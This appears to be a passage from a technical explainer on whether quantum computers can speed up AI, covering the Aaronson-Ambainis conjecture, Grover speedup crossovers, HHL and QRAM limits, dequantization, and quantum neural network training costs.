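Aaronson and Andris Ambainis proposed a conjecture to make precise the idea that enormous quantum speedups need structure. Aaronson presented it in a 2008 lecture, and it remained open until November 2026, when Turturean published an AI-assisted proof in *A Proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture*.

When a quantum algorithm makes *T* queries to a string of bits and then answers yes or no, its probability of answering yes, *p*, depends on the string. Earlier researchers had shown that *p* is always a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*, meaning a sum of terms that each multiply together at most 2*T* bits.

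The influence of a bit is the squared change in *p* when that bit flips, averaged over all possible strings. Some simple cases show how this works:

- If *p* equals the first bit, flipping that bit always changes *p* by 1, so its influence is 1. All other bits have influence 0.
- If *p* is the majority vote of three bits, each has influence 1/2, because flipping one matters only when the other two disagree.
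- If *p* is the average of a million bits, flipping one changes *p* by a millionth, so every influence is only 10⁻¹².

In the last case, no bit has much influence on *p*, but *p* also hardly varies. It is almost always within 0.002 of 1/2, so a classical program could answer "about 1/2" without looking at the string. Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that every low-degree polynomial whose values stay between 0 and 1 either is nearly constant or has some bit with substantial influence.

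Turturean proved that if the polynomial has degree *d* and variance *v*, some bit has influence of at least (*v*/*d*)⁷. For degree 10 and variance 0.1, this guarantees an influence of only 10⁻¹⁴, but the bound doesn't depend on the length of the string. Previous bounds for the general case shrank exponentially as the degree grew, so they were too weak to limit quantum speedups.

The proof gives each bit of each input a weight, chosen so that flipping any group of bits changes *p* by no more than the group's total weight. Earlier work had shown that weights adding up to about *d*² are always enough. Turturean's main new step is to show that if a yes-or-no function gives both answers often and most inputs have small total weights, some bit must have a large influence. Rounding *p* up or down at a suitable cutoff then extends the result from yes-or-no functions to probabilities.

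A classical program can use this to imitate the quantum algorithm. It finds the most influential bit, queries it, puts the answer into the polynomial and repeats until the result is nearly constant. The influences add up to at most 2*T* at the start, and each query reduces the expected remaining total by the influence of the queried bit. Turturean calculates that at most (4*T*)⁸/(*ε*¹⁴*δ*⁸) queries are therefore enough to estimate *p* to within *ε* on all but a fraction *δ* of strings. Four days after Turturean posted the proof, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) reduced the dependence on *T* to the sixth power for computing yes-or-no functions.

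A quantum algorithm for a yes-or-no question cannot have a superpolynomial advantage in queries on typical unstructured strings. Such an advantage requires a promise, which is a guarantee that the input belongs to some special set. Shor's algorithm relies on the promise that the string is periodic. Only one in 2⁹⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits repeats every 100 bits. The bound from Huffstutler and colleagues includes the inverse square of the fraction of strings that satisfy the promise, so for a promise this rare, the bound is too large to rule out such an advantage.

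A simple bias in the data is not enough. *Distributional Variants of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Girish, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) had already shown that the conjecture is equivalent to versions in which each bit is 1 with a fixed probability other than 1/2, or in which every string has the same proportion of ones. Turturean's proof therefore also proves these versions.

### Speedups that the theorem allows

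The theorem covers only yes-or-no questions. Takashi Yamakawa and Mark Zhandry found a problem with a string as its answer that a quantum algorithm can solve with exponentially fewer queries than a classical one, even though the black box is completely random. This speedup requires no promise about the input.

The theorem also does not rule out large polynomial speedups. A sixth-power bound would allow a quantum computer to need a thousand queries where a classical one needs 10¹⁸. The theorem also limits only the number of queries, not the time the classical program spends working out which bit to query next.

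The theorem doesn't apply to factoring or to simulating a known molecule, because their inputs are fully visible and the difficulty is in the calculation, not in reading the input. The theorem doesn't determine how long that calculation must take on a classical computer.

Text, images and scientific data are far from random, so the theorem does not exclude large quantum gains in learning from them. But someone who expects an exponential gain on a yes-or-no question should be able to say which structure the quantum algorithm would use. Pointing out that the data has patterns isn't enough, because classical neural networks learn from patterns too.

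### When a quadratic speedup pays off

Many proposed uses of quantum computers in AI and business rely on Grover's algorithm or something similar. Suppose that checking one candidate takes *c* seconds on a classical computer and *q* seconds on a quantum computer, including error correction. Ignoring constant factors near 1, searching *N* candidates takes *cN* seconds classically and *q*√*N* seconds on the quantum computer. The two times are equal when √*N* = *q*/*c*, so the crossover is at

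*N* = (*q*/*c*)²,

and both searches take *q*²/*c* seconds there. The inputs in this table are illustrative rather than measurements of real machines. Each GPU checks one candidate per nanosecond.

| Quantum time per check | Classical competitor | Candidates at crossover | Running time at crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 1 GPU | 10¹⁶ | 116 days |
| 0.1 seconds | 1,000 GPUs | 10²² | 317 years |
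| 1 millisecond | 1 GPU | 10¹² | 17 minutes |
| 1 millisecond | 1,000 GPUs | 10¹⁸ | 12 days |

Below the crossover, the classical computer is faster. If each quantum check takes 0.1 seconds, a thousand GPUs are therefore a better choice than one quantum computer for any search that has to finish within a human lifetime. A thousand GPUs make a classical search a thousand times faster, but splitting the list among a thousand quantum computers makes a quantum search only about 32 times faster. Even with a thousand of each, a search at the crossover would take 116 days.

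The running time at the crossover grows with the square of *q*, so making the quantum computer a hundred times faster cuts that time by a factor of 10,000. A better algorithm would help even more. With a quartic speedup, the quantum computer needs only the fourth root of the classical number of steps. At 0.1 seconds per check, it would then overtake a thousand GPUs after about eight minutes.

*Focus beyond Quadratic Speedups for Error-Corrected Quantum Advantage* (Babbush et al., 2021) estimated running times for error-corrected quantum computers. It concluded that quadratic speedups would not give early machines an advantage without much better error correction, and that quartic speedups looked far more practical. *Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) reached a similar conclusion by comparing quantum computers with a single GPU.

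According to *Assessing fault-tolerant quantum advantage for k-SAT with structure* (2024), a study of satisfiability problems, even moderate classical parallel computing can cancel a full quadratic speedup if the calculation has to finish in a reasonable time. The study's comparison also favored the quantum algorithm, which ran many operations in parallel while the classical solver did not. The quantum algorithm only had to detect that a solution existed, whereas a useful solver has to produce the solution.

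Aaronson accepts that fault tolerance could push practical gains from Grover's algorithm far into the future. He thinks Shor's algorithm has better prospects in the medium term because an exponential speedup can make up for much slower hardware.

### What the fall of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured that every classical algorithm for 3-SAT needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of variables. If this conjecture, called the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is true, faster algorithms might reduce the 1.307 in 1.307ⁿ, but not below some limit greater than 1.

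In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published algorithms that refute the hypothesis. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time as

2^(*O*(*n* log log *n*/√log *n*)),

where *O* hides a constant factor. It applies to clauses of any fixed maximum length. The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, although only slightly.

Grover's search takes 2^(*n*/2) steps, and the exponent grows in proportion to *n*. One can infer that, on large enough 3-SAT formulas, the new classical algorithms beat both Grover's search and the improved quantum search at 1.143ⁿ. A quantum computer could run the new algorithms too, so it would not be slower, but it would no longer have a known speedup on very large 3-SAT problems. Adding Grover's search to the new algorithms would not obviously restore that speedup, because they count all the solutions, and Grover-style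 methods have no known quadratic advantage at exact counting.

In practice, nothing changes for now. Even if the hidden constant were 1, the factor (log log *n*)/√(log *n*) would not fall to 1/2 until *n* reached about 2²⁵⁶, close to the number of atoms in the observable universe, leaving aside trivially small formulas. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) compares the algorithms with the best earlier classical methods. In the most favourable case, counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, Anthropic's method is faster only above about 2⁴²⁰ clauses, even after improvements that lowered the threshold from 2³³⁸⁵⁸. For general 3-SAT, the estimated threshold is 2^(8.6 billion) variables. OpenAI's algorithms have even higher thresholds.

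Majdoddin also proved that better constants would not be enough. Under the paper's cost model, no algorithm in a broad class that includes Anthropic's can offer a speedup on general 3-SAT below about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ variables, so a usable method would need a new idea. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expects no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside the field, but he also noted that improvements usually follow a first breakthrough (The Standard, 2026).

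The refutation also applies to some optimisation problems, such as vertex cover, which asks for the smallest set of points in a network that touches every link. The refutation doesn't obviously extend to versions where the chosen points must also form a single connected piece. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) explains that the natural way to express this condition takes about *n* log *n* variables, and with that many the new running time is no longer subexponential.

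Grover's search is still quadratically faster than known classical methods on some harder problems. Aaronson, in *Xavier Waintal responds (tl;dr Grover is still quadratically faster)*, recommends circuit SAT as an example. The problem is to decide whether any setting of a logic circuit's *n* inputs makes its output true. Grover's search takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, and the best general classical methods take close to 2ⁿ. Rewriting the circuit as a 3-SAT formula adds a variable for nearly every gate, which cancels the benefit of the new 3-SAT algorithms unless the circuit is small. Brunner and colleagues add that a similar hypothesis about formulas with clauses of unlimited length remains open.

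### Optimisation

Planning a delivery route or designing a chip means searching a huge number of options for a good one. A quantum computer can use Grover's search repeatedly to find an option better than the best so far. The speedup is at most quadratic, so the same crossover problem applies. It is also measured against checking every option, which ordinary optimisation software seldom does.

Quantum annealing looks for the best option by representing it as the lowest-energy state of a set of qubits. Engineers set up interactions between the qubits so that each arrangement of 0s and 1s represents an option, and better options have lower energy. The machine starts in the lowest-energy state of a much simpler system and gradually changes into the system that represents the problem. If the change is slow enough, the qubits stay in the lowest-energy state and end at the best answer. The time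 required depends on the smallest gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies during the change. On hard problems this gap can shrink exponentially as the problem grows, so annealing has no general guarantee of a speedup. Aaronson mentions annealing as one way a Grover-type speedup might become useful without full fault tolerance.

Decoded quantum interferometry, which Stephen Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is more like Shor's algorithm. It uses a Fourier transform to make good solutions more likely, but preparing the necessary superposition requires solving a decoding problem, similar to correcting errors in a garbled message. For one problem about fitting polynomials to lists of allowed values, an efficient decoder already existed, and the quantum method found better solutions than any efficient classical algorithm known at the time. The method relies on the structure of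 the polynomials, and most scheduling or routing problems have no comparable structure that anyone knows how to use.

Aaronson doubts that anything will beat Grover's algorithm at generic search, but in 2023 he was more hopeful about particular NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP. He thought quantum algorithms might solve some of them in around 2^(√*n*) steps instead of 2ⁿ. As of October 2026, classical algorithms are still far from that speed. Brunner and colleagues recommend replacing the Exponential Time Hypothesis with an older, weaker conjecture from 1990. If that conjecture is true, no classical algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(√*n*) steps, so a quantum algorithm that did would have a superpolynomial advantage over every classical one.

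## Could a quantum computer speed up the mathematics of training a neural network?

Most of the arithmetic in deep learning is linear algebra, which deals with vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers). Since 2008, physicists have had a quantum algorithm that handles some matrix problems in exponentially fewer steps than known classical methods. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026), a review from Google's AI and quantum laboratories, reports that the quantum advantage often shrinks when someone counts all the resources a real problem needs. It also says that outsiders often see AI training as an obvious use for such algorithms.

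Training a neural network mainly involves multiplying matrices and applying a nonlinear function between layers, but the quantum algorithm solves systems of linear equations. To use it, researchers must restate training as such a system, load the data into qubits and get a useful answer out.

### The HHL algorithm

A system of linear equations has the form *Ax* = *b*, where *A* is a known matrix with *N* rows and columns, *b* is a known vector and *x* is the unknown. *Quantum algorithm for linear systems of equations* (Harrow, Hassidim and Lloyd, 2008) introduced a method now known as HHL, after their initials. It relies on eigenvectors, which are vectors that *A* stretches or shrinks without turning them. The stretching factor is the eigenvalue. One can solve the system by splitting *b* into eigenvectors and dividing each part by its eigenvalue.

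Take the equations ¾*x*₁ + ¼*x*₂ = 1 and ¼*x*₁ + ¾*x*₂ = 0. The matrix has the eigenvectors (1, 1), with eigenvalue 1, and (1, −1), with eigenvalue ½. The right-hand side, (1, 0), contains equal parts of both. HHL proceeds as follows:

1. The computer stores *b* in the amplitudes of log₂ *N* qubits. Here one qubit is enough, with amplitudes 1 and 0.
2. It lets the qubits evolve under a process that *A* determines, for a superposition of different times. Each eigenvector changes at a rate that depends on its eigenvalue. A Fourier transform, as in Shor's algorithm, turns these rates into numbers in a separate set of qubits. The part along (1, 1) now carries the label 1, and the part along (1, −1) carries the label ½.
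3. It rotates one more qubit, the flag, by an amount that depends on the label. The flag's amplitude for reading 1 becomes ½ for the part along (1, 1) and 1 for the part along (1, −1), in inverse proportion to the eigenvalues.
4. It runs step 2 backwards to erase the labels and then measures the flag. With probability 5/8 the flag reads 1, which leaves the two parts in the ratio 1 to 2. Adding (1, 1) to twice (1, −1) gives (3, −1), so the remaining amplitudes are proportional to the solution, *x*₁ = 3/2 and *x*₂ = −1/2. If the flag reads 0, the computer starts again.

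The solution is now in the amplitudes, which nobody can read directly. A measurement gives the first position with probability 9/10 and the second with probability 1/10. To estimate these probabilities, the user has to repeat the whole procedure many times, and this measurement would still not reveal the minus sign.

Ignoring factors that grow more slowly, the running time is proportional to

log *N* · *s*²*κ*²/*ε*,

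where *s* is the largest number of nonzero entries in any row, *κ* (the condition number) is the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, and *ε* is the error allowed in the answer. A standard classical method, conjugate gradient, takes about *N* · *s*√*κ* · log(1/*ε*) steps if all the eigenvalues are positive. Researchers have since improved HHL. Childs, Kothari and Somma (2015), in *Quantum algorithm for systems of linear equations with exponentially improved dependence*, on precision, replaced the factor 1/*ε* with a power of log(1/*ε*). In the same year Aaronson, in *Quantum Machine Learning Algorithms*, put the running time at roughly log *N* · *κs*/*ε*, which grows in proportion to *κ* and *s* instead of their squares.

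The table compares these formulas for a trillion equations and an error of 0.01, leaving out constant factors.

| Matrix | Original HHL | Aaronson's 2015 formula | Conjugate gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| *κ* = 1,000, *s* = 10 | 4 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10⁷ | 2 × 10¹⁵ |
| *κ* = 1,000,000, *s* = 10 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| *κ* = 1,000, *s* = 10,000 | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The theoretical savings are large, and for some systems they are almost certainly real. Harrow and colleagues proved that any quantum computation can be expressed as a linear system, so a classical method that always matched HHL could efficiently simulate every quantum computer. But Aaronson points out that the systems this proof produces are very artificial. The step counts also assume that *b* is already encoded in the qubits and that nobody needs to read out all of *x*.

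### Aaronson's four conditions

Aaronson's essay lists four conditions that a problem must meet to keep HHL's exponential speedup. One is that *b* can be loaded quickly. If a simple formula gives the entries of *b*, the quantum computer may be able to generate them itself, but ordinary data has no such formula. *From Bits to Qubits* (Zhang, Rattew and colleagues, 2026) reports that loading arbitrary values into the amplitudes of *n* qubits takes a number of gates proportional to the number of values, 2ⁿ.

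Suppose a language model's training set contains 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An address of 44 qubits can number them all, because 2⁴⁴ is about 17.6 trillion. But if the machine loads one token per microsecond, one pass takes 15 million seconds, or about 174 days. A thousand loaders working in parallel could finish in about four hours, but each would need its own quantum hardware. Measuring the quantum state destroys it, and an unknown state can't be copied, so a new run generally requires loading the data again.

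The matrix must also be well conditioned, meaning that *κ* is small. If *κ* grows as a power of *N*, the exponential speedup disappears. Further improvements are unlikely to remove this limit, because Harrow and colleagues showed that a running time growing more slowly than *κ* would give quantum computers implausible powers. They suggest leaving out the directions with small eigenvalues, or multiplying the system by a second matrix that makes it easier to solve.

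For neural networks, this matters most in Newton's method, an alternative to gradient descent that solves a linear system at every step. The matrix in that system is the Hessian, which describes how the gradient changes as the weights change. *Towards provably efficient quantum algorithms for large-scale machine-learning models* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the Hessian of an image-recognition network had an extremely large number of eigenvalues close to zero. *κ* is enormous unless the algorithm ignores the directions corresponding to those eigenvalues.

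HHL also works best when the matrix is sparse, meaning that the number of nonzero entries in each row, *s*, is small, but the weight matrices of many language models have hardly any zeros. Each neuron in Meta's Llama 3 405B has about 16,000 connections to the next layer, according to *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025). When a matrix has no zeros, *s* equals *N*, so even the improved running time grows in proportion to *N*. The classical time grows as *N*², which leaves a quadratic speedup at best.

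The last condition is that the user needs only a little information about *x*. Reading all *N* entries takes at least about *N* runs, which cancels the exponential speedup. Training has to produce every weight, and Llama 3 405B has 405 billion of them. At one millisecond per run, reading them would take about 13 years, even if each run revealed one weight exactly.

Some problems in physics fit these conditions much better. Aaronson's example is a 2013 proposal by Clader, Jacobs and Sprouse to calculate how smooth objects scatter radio waves. The matrix is sparse, its entries come from formulas, and it appears well conditioned after some preparation. An engineer also needs only a few numbers from the solution. But Clader and colleagues could not rule out a classical algorithm that uses the same special features.

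### Quantum memory

Many proposals avoid the 174 days of loading by assuming quantum random access memory, or QRAM. If the input is address 5, the device returns item 5, as ordinary memory does. If the input is a superposition of all addresses, the output is a superposition in which each address is paired with its item.

The best-known design, the bucket brigade, is a binary tree of switches with the data at the ends of the branches. The first qubit of the address sets the top switch to left or right. The next qubit follows that path and sets a switch on the second level, and so on. A 44-qubit address passes through only 44 levels, so reading could be very fast. The tree still needs about as many switches as there are items of data.

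An ordinary memory chip also has a huge number of switches, but once built they work without intervention. In most quantum computers, a gate is an action, such as a laser pulse, that control electronics must perform on a qubit. To look up a superposition of addresses, the electronics must act on every branch of the tree. Jaques and Rattew (2023), in *QRAM*, use a counting argument to show that clever circuit design cannot avoid this. A table of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible contents, and each needs a different circuit. There are too few small circuits for all of them, so most tables need a number of gates roughly proportional to *N*.

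Error correction multiplies this overhead. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) notes that protecting every gate in the tree removes the quantum advantage in many applications, including Grover's search. *A distillation-teleportation protocol for fault-tolerant QRAM* (Dalzell, Gilyén and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that an 8-gigabyte memory of this kind would take quadrillions of physical qubits. Fifteen trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, take up about 32 terabytes, which is 4,000 times the capacity of that memory.

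The control electronics are also a problem because they amount to a huge classical parallel computer that could do the linear algebra itself. Jaques and Rattew compared these two uses of the same hardware and found that quantum computing had no advantage for dense matrices in how the running time grows. For sparse matrices, it had at most a square-root advantage, and only at an intermediate scale where wiring limits the classical processors but the speed of light does not yet slow down the QRAM.

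These objections apply to active QRAM, which needs outside control for every read. A passive QRAM would work by itself once the address entered, like light passing through a fixed arrangement of mirrors. Dalzell and colleagues say nobody has a fully convincing design for one, although no known law of physics rules it out. *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory* (2025) describes a version of the bucket brigade built in a laboratory, but a memory for training data would need trillions of addresses.

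A passive device would also be noisy, and it would act on physical qubits, while a fault-tolerant program runs on logical ones. In a method developed by Dalzell and colleagues, the device prepares many imperfect states, and the main computer purifies them into a single good one, which it uses to perform the read on logical qubits. The number of error-corrected operations grows only as a power of the number of address qubits. But each round leaves a correction, which is itself a read of a different table, so a classical computer has to recalculate the whole table before the next round. For a 44-qubit address, one read could take 44 rounds.

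Small quantum memories are much more realistic. Quantum programs for factoring and chemistry use tables of roughly 30,000 to 30 million bits, and their published running times include the time needed to read every entry. Machine learning may also tolerate more noise than most applications. Jaques and Rattew point out that language models can still work with weights rounded to as few as two bits, so a QRAM without error correction might be good enough for some tasks. A newer technique called quantum oracle sketching avoids storing the data.

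### Ewin Tang and dequantization

A quantum algorithm that assumes a convenient memory should be compared with a classical algorithm that has something equally convenient. Aaronson's 2015 essay gives the example of a 2013 quantum algorithm that decides which of two groups a data point is closer to. For groups of *m* points with *n* coordinates each, it takes about log(*mn*)/*ε* steps. But it can prepare its states easily only if no small set of coordinates dominates the rest. In that case, random sampling on a classical computer takes about log(*mn*)/*ε*² steps, so the speedup that had appeared exponential is at most quadratic.

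A more important case was a 2016 algorithm by Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash for recommending products. It takes a table of which users like which products and assumes the table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of taste explain most of it. Its running time grew only as a power of the logarithm of the table's size. Aaronson's 2018 blog post *Customers who liked this quantum recommendation engine might also like its dequantization* called it arguably the strongest candidate until then for an exponential speedup on a real machine-learning problem. Aaronson had asked an undergraduate, Ewin Tang, to prove that no classical algorithm could match it, but after a year of trying, Tang found one that did.

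Kerenidis and Prakash stored their data in a binary tree so that a quantum computer could load it quickly. Tang noticed that the same tree helps a classical computer. A program can use it to look up entries, find the length of a vector, and pick a random position with probability proportional to the square of the entry there. This is called sample and query access. The random picks follow the same distribution as measurements of a quantum state with those entries as amplitudes.

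For example, the vector (3, 4) has squared length 25, so the program picks the first position with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. Suppose it is estimating the inner product with (2, 1), which is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10. Each time it picks a position, it divides the second vector's entry there by the first vector's entry and multiplies by 25. This gives 16.67 for the first position and 6.25 for the second. The average over many picks is 9/25 × 16.67 + 16/25 × 6.25 = 10. Reaching a given relative accuracy takes the same number of picks for two vectors with a billion entries.

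The recommendation algorithm, as Tang, in *An overview of quantum-inspired classical sampling*, explains it, combines this trick with an older method for approximating large tables:

1. Pick a small number of rows and columns at random, favouring those with large entries, to form a much smaller table.
2. Use ordinary linear algebra to find the main patterns of taste in the small table. Because the full table has low rank, these patterns approximately describe it too.
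3. Estimate how well the user matches each pattern, with the inner-product trick.
4. Combine the patterns and pick a product at random, rejecting some picks so that each product comes up with the right probability.

The number of lookups does not depend on how many users and products there are, so Tang's method was also exponentially faster than earlier classical algorithms. Finding a classical algorithm that matches a quantum one is called dequantization. The guaranteed running time of the 2018 version contained exponents of 33 and 24, which made the algorithm far from practical, although Aaronson expected it to run much faster than guaranteed. Tang cautions that the new methods make larger errors than standard ones and need the data in a special structure.

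Tang and others soon dequantized more algorithms, including those for principal component analysis (which finds the main patterns in a dataset), sorting points into known groups, and solving low-rank linear systems. These algorithms had been the most practical proposals in quantum machine learning. Tang's rule of thumb is that linear algebra with few underlying dimensions can probably be dequantized.

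Dequantization has not removed the quantum speedup for HHL on sparse matrices of high rank, or for problems that involve a Fourier transform. Given sample and query access to a vector with *n* entries, a classical computer still needs about *n* lookups to sample a position according to the vector's Fourier transform, while a quantum computer can do it quickly once it has loaded the vector. Some smaller speedups also remain where dequantization works. Jaques and Rattew compared methods for applying a polynomial of degree *k* to a matrix and found that the quantum method needs about *k* reads, while the best classical methods at the time took about *k*⁹ steps. For *k* = 10, that is about ten reads against a billion steps. This advantage assumes QRAM that uses few resources per read, and it also disappears with active QRAM.

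### Proposals for training

*Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* describes a 2021 proposal by Zlokapa and colleagues to apply HHL directly to neural networks. The proposal uses the fact that an extremely wide network behaves like a simpler model called a kernel method, which predicts by comparing a new input with every training example. Training this model means solving a linear system whose matrix records how similar each pair of examples is. HHL might do this in time proportional to the logarithm of the number of examples. However, it produces the prediction that a trained network would make, not weights that a classical computer could use afterwards. *Quantum Deep Learning* (2026) adds that the kernel approximation holds only in a special regime, and that any overall speedup still depends on fast loading and readout. The review concludes that practical advantage "remains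 distant".

Liu and colleagues proposed using a quantum computer to carry out gradient descent on a network that classical computers have already pre-trained. A classical program deletes most of the weights and loads the rest into a quantum computer, which calculates the effect of many training steps together. Measurements then recover the new weights.

Gradient descent is usually nonlinear, so the plan must first make it linear. Suppose that in each step a weight *u* changes by −0.1*u* + 0.05*u*². If one treats *u*² as a separate unknown, *v*, the change becomes −0.1*u* + 0.05*v*, which is linear. But the change in *v* depends on *u*³ and *u*⁴, so these also become unknowns, and the list never ends. This procedure is called Carleman linearization. If *u* is shrinking towards zero, the high powers soon become negligible and one can cut the list short. The equations for all the training steps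 then form one very large linear system, which a variant of HHL can solve.

Under the right conditions, the time needed for *T* steps on a model with *n* weights grows as *T*² times a power of log *n*. Gradient descent on a classical computer takes time proportional to at least *n* for every step. The speedup requires three things:

- The network and its weights must be sparse, and must stay so as the model grows. In their simulations, Liu and colleagues kept the largest 10 percent of the weights. For a model the size of Llama 3 405B, this would still leave about 40 billion weights to load and read out, and the number would grow in proportion to the model.
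- Training must be dissipative, which means that small errors mostly die out, as in the example of the shrinking weight. Liu and colleagues found this early in training, but the estimated error later grew exponentially. They restarted the process every 100 steps, which reduced the network's accuracy.
- The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, must be small, and there must be an explicit formula for the gradient in terms of the weights. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a formula may not be available for complicated networks.

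The researchers tested these conditions on classical computers, using an image-recognition network with 7 million weights. For a second network, with 103 million weights, they examined only the Hessian at the start of training. These early results suggest that some pruned image networks may meet the conditions for part of their training. Large language models would have to meet them at a scale thousands of times greater, and classical computers would still do the original pre-training.

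*A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (November 2026) analysed this approach using more realistic assumptions about its runtime. It estimated that the quantum method would overtake classical training only for models with more than 10²⁰ parameters, about 250 million times as many as Llama 3 405B. Training a model of that size would take more than 10¹⁹ seconds, over 20 times the age of the universe. Even this would require favourable sparsity and an efficient way to construct the gradient. Better algorithms could lower these figures, but they would have to do so by many orders of magnitude to make the method practical.

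*Quantum sequel of neural network training* (2025) uses a D-Wave quantum annealer, rather than HHL, to search for good weights. It reports that training time grows more slowly with this method than with classical ones, and suggests that a better annealer could add a Grover-type speedup. Unlike the other proposals, it has a result from real hardware. But slower growth on small networks does not establish that the method would be faster for a language model, and the annealer would have to represent billions of weights.

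### Proposals for running trained networks

Running a finished network looks easier, because the weights are fixed and the output can be small. A language model, for instance, only has to pick the next token. Most current language models are transformers, which use an operation called self-attention. For each token, the model scores its relevance to every other token, uses a function called softmax to turn the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and uses those numbers to take a weighted average of information from all the tokens.

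*Quantum Transformer* (2024) gives a quantum version of self-attention. It assumes that its matrices are already available as block encodings, which are quantum circuits that contain a scaled copy of a matrix as one part of a larger operation. The tutorial *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) explains that the algorithm replaces the exponentials in softmax with polynomials because exponentials take many operations on a quantum computer. *Quantum element-wise transforms* (2026) extends these results but mostly keeps the same assumption about the input. For a trained language model, someone would still have to build the block encodings from billions of stored weights.

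Real transformers have many layers. Rattew, Huang and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating Inference for Multilayer Neural Networks with Quantum Computers* that earlier quantum designs had to measure the data and reload it between layers, which limits any speedup. They found a way to run several layers of an image-recognition network without this step. The speedup depends on what is in QRAM. If QRAM holds both the inputs and the weights, the running time grows only as a power of the logarithm of the input size, as long as the number of layers is fixed. The speedup is quartic with only the weights in QRAM and quadratic with no QRAM at all. The quartic and quadratic speedups apply to shallow networks of a special design and are relative to exact classical calculation, though classical networks often work well with approximate arithmetic.

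The running time rises very quickly with the number of layers. Quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes, so a nonlinear layer has to use its input several times, and the computer must rerun the circuit for all the earlier layers each time. For an input of a million numbers and an error of 0.01, the main factor in the running time is about 76,000 for two layers and 3 × 10²⁴ for ten. Rattew and colleagues suspect there may be no general way to avoid this. They think other techniques might allow up to 25 layers, and that quantum computers are best suited to wide, shallow networks. GPUs are also good at those, because they can do the calculations within a layer in parallel.

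## What have quantum neural networks and quantum reinforcement learning achieved?

HHL and its descendants aim to speed up the mathematics of ordinary neural networks. Another approach is to train a quantum circuit instead of a network. Small circuits of this kind run on today's noisy machines, so researchers have tested them on handwriting, clouds, bond trades and, in 2026, a widely used language model. Careful comparisons have so far found that classical models do as well or better on ordinary data.

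### From input to output

A variational circuit, or quantum neural network, is a quantum circuit with adjustable settings that a program trains like the weights of a neural network. It makes a prediction and learns from it in four steps:

1. Each number in the input sets the angle of a rotation on one of the qubits.
2. Further rotations, with trainable angles, change the amplitudes, and gates that act on pairs of qubits entangle them. The circuit may repeat these two steps several times.
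3. A measurement gives a 0 or a 1 for each qubit. The computer runs the same circuit hundreds or thousands of times and averages the readings.
4. A classical program turns the averages into a prediction, calculates the loss and adjusts the trainable angles.

In a one-qubit example, the qubit starts at 0, the input rotates it by 40 degrees, and a trainable gate rotates it by another 20. The total rotation of 60 degrees gives amplitudes of cos 30° and sin 30°, or about 0.87 and 0.5, so a measurement gives 0 three times out of four. If a 0 counts as +1 and a 1 as −1, the average reading is 0.5, or cos 60°. For any input angle *x* and trainable angle *θ*, the output is cos(*x* + *θ*).

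Quantum gates act linearly on amplitudes, but this output is a curve in *x* because the input enters as an angle. A circuit that encodes the same input several times produces a sum of waves with different frequencies, which can fit more complicated curves. With well-chosen scaling, six encodings give on the order of 3⁶ (729) frequencies.

### What a gradient costs

Training the circuit requires calculating how the output changes with each angle. The parameter-shift rule does this by running the circuit with the angle a quarter-turn higher, then a quarter-turn lower, and taking half the difference. In the example, the two outputs are cos 150° = −0.87 and cos(−30°) = 0.87. Half the difference is −0.87, which is exactly the slope of the cosine at 60 degrees. A tiny shift would also work in principle, but the random error in the averages would be much larger than the difference.

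The rule needs two circuit evaluations for every parameter. Backpropagation gets the whole gradient of a classical network with a small multiple of the computation needed for one forward pass, however many weights the network has, because it saves the intermediate results of every layer and reuses them on the way back. A quantum computer has no general way to do the same, because measuring the state mid-circuit would destroy it and an unknown state can't be copied.

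Computing one gradient for a circuit with a billion parameters takes two billion circuit evaluations. At 1,000 repetitions per evaluation and one millisecond per repetition, that is two billion seconds, or about 63 years. A machine a thousand times faster would take 23 days per gradient, and training a large model takes many thousands of gradients.

Most researchers avoid this by training the circuit in a classical simulation, where backpropagation works. This requires a circuit small or simple enough to simulate. In *Image Classification on IBM Quantum Computers*, Park, Cha and colleagues (2026) also tried a method that tests different settings without using gradients. Their circuit had only 15 trainable angles, and fine-tuning them on the quantum chip brought no measurable improvement over training in simulation. They recommend using today's quantum hardware only to run circuits already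 trained on a classical computer.

### Barren plateaus

Even on a fast quantum computer, gradients may be too small to be worth measuring. This happens on a barren plateau, where the loss is almost the same for nearly every choice of settings. If the settings are random, the gradient averages close to zero, and its variance, which measures how far a typical gradient is from that average, shrinks exponentially with the number of qubits.

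The table is based on a gradient variance of 1/2ⁿ for *n* qubits, so the typical gradient is 1/√(2ⁿ). The random error in an average of *R* readings is about 1/√*R*, so the computer needs about 2ⁿ repetitions to make the error as small as the gradient.

| Qubits | Typical gradient | Repetitions needed | Time at 1 millisecond each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03 | 1,000 | 1 second |
| 20 | 0.001 | 1 million | 17 minutes |
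| 30 | 0.00003 | 1 billion | 12 days |
| 50 | 0.00000003 | 10¹⁵ | 36,000 years |

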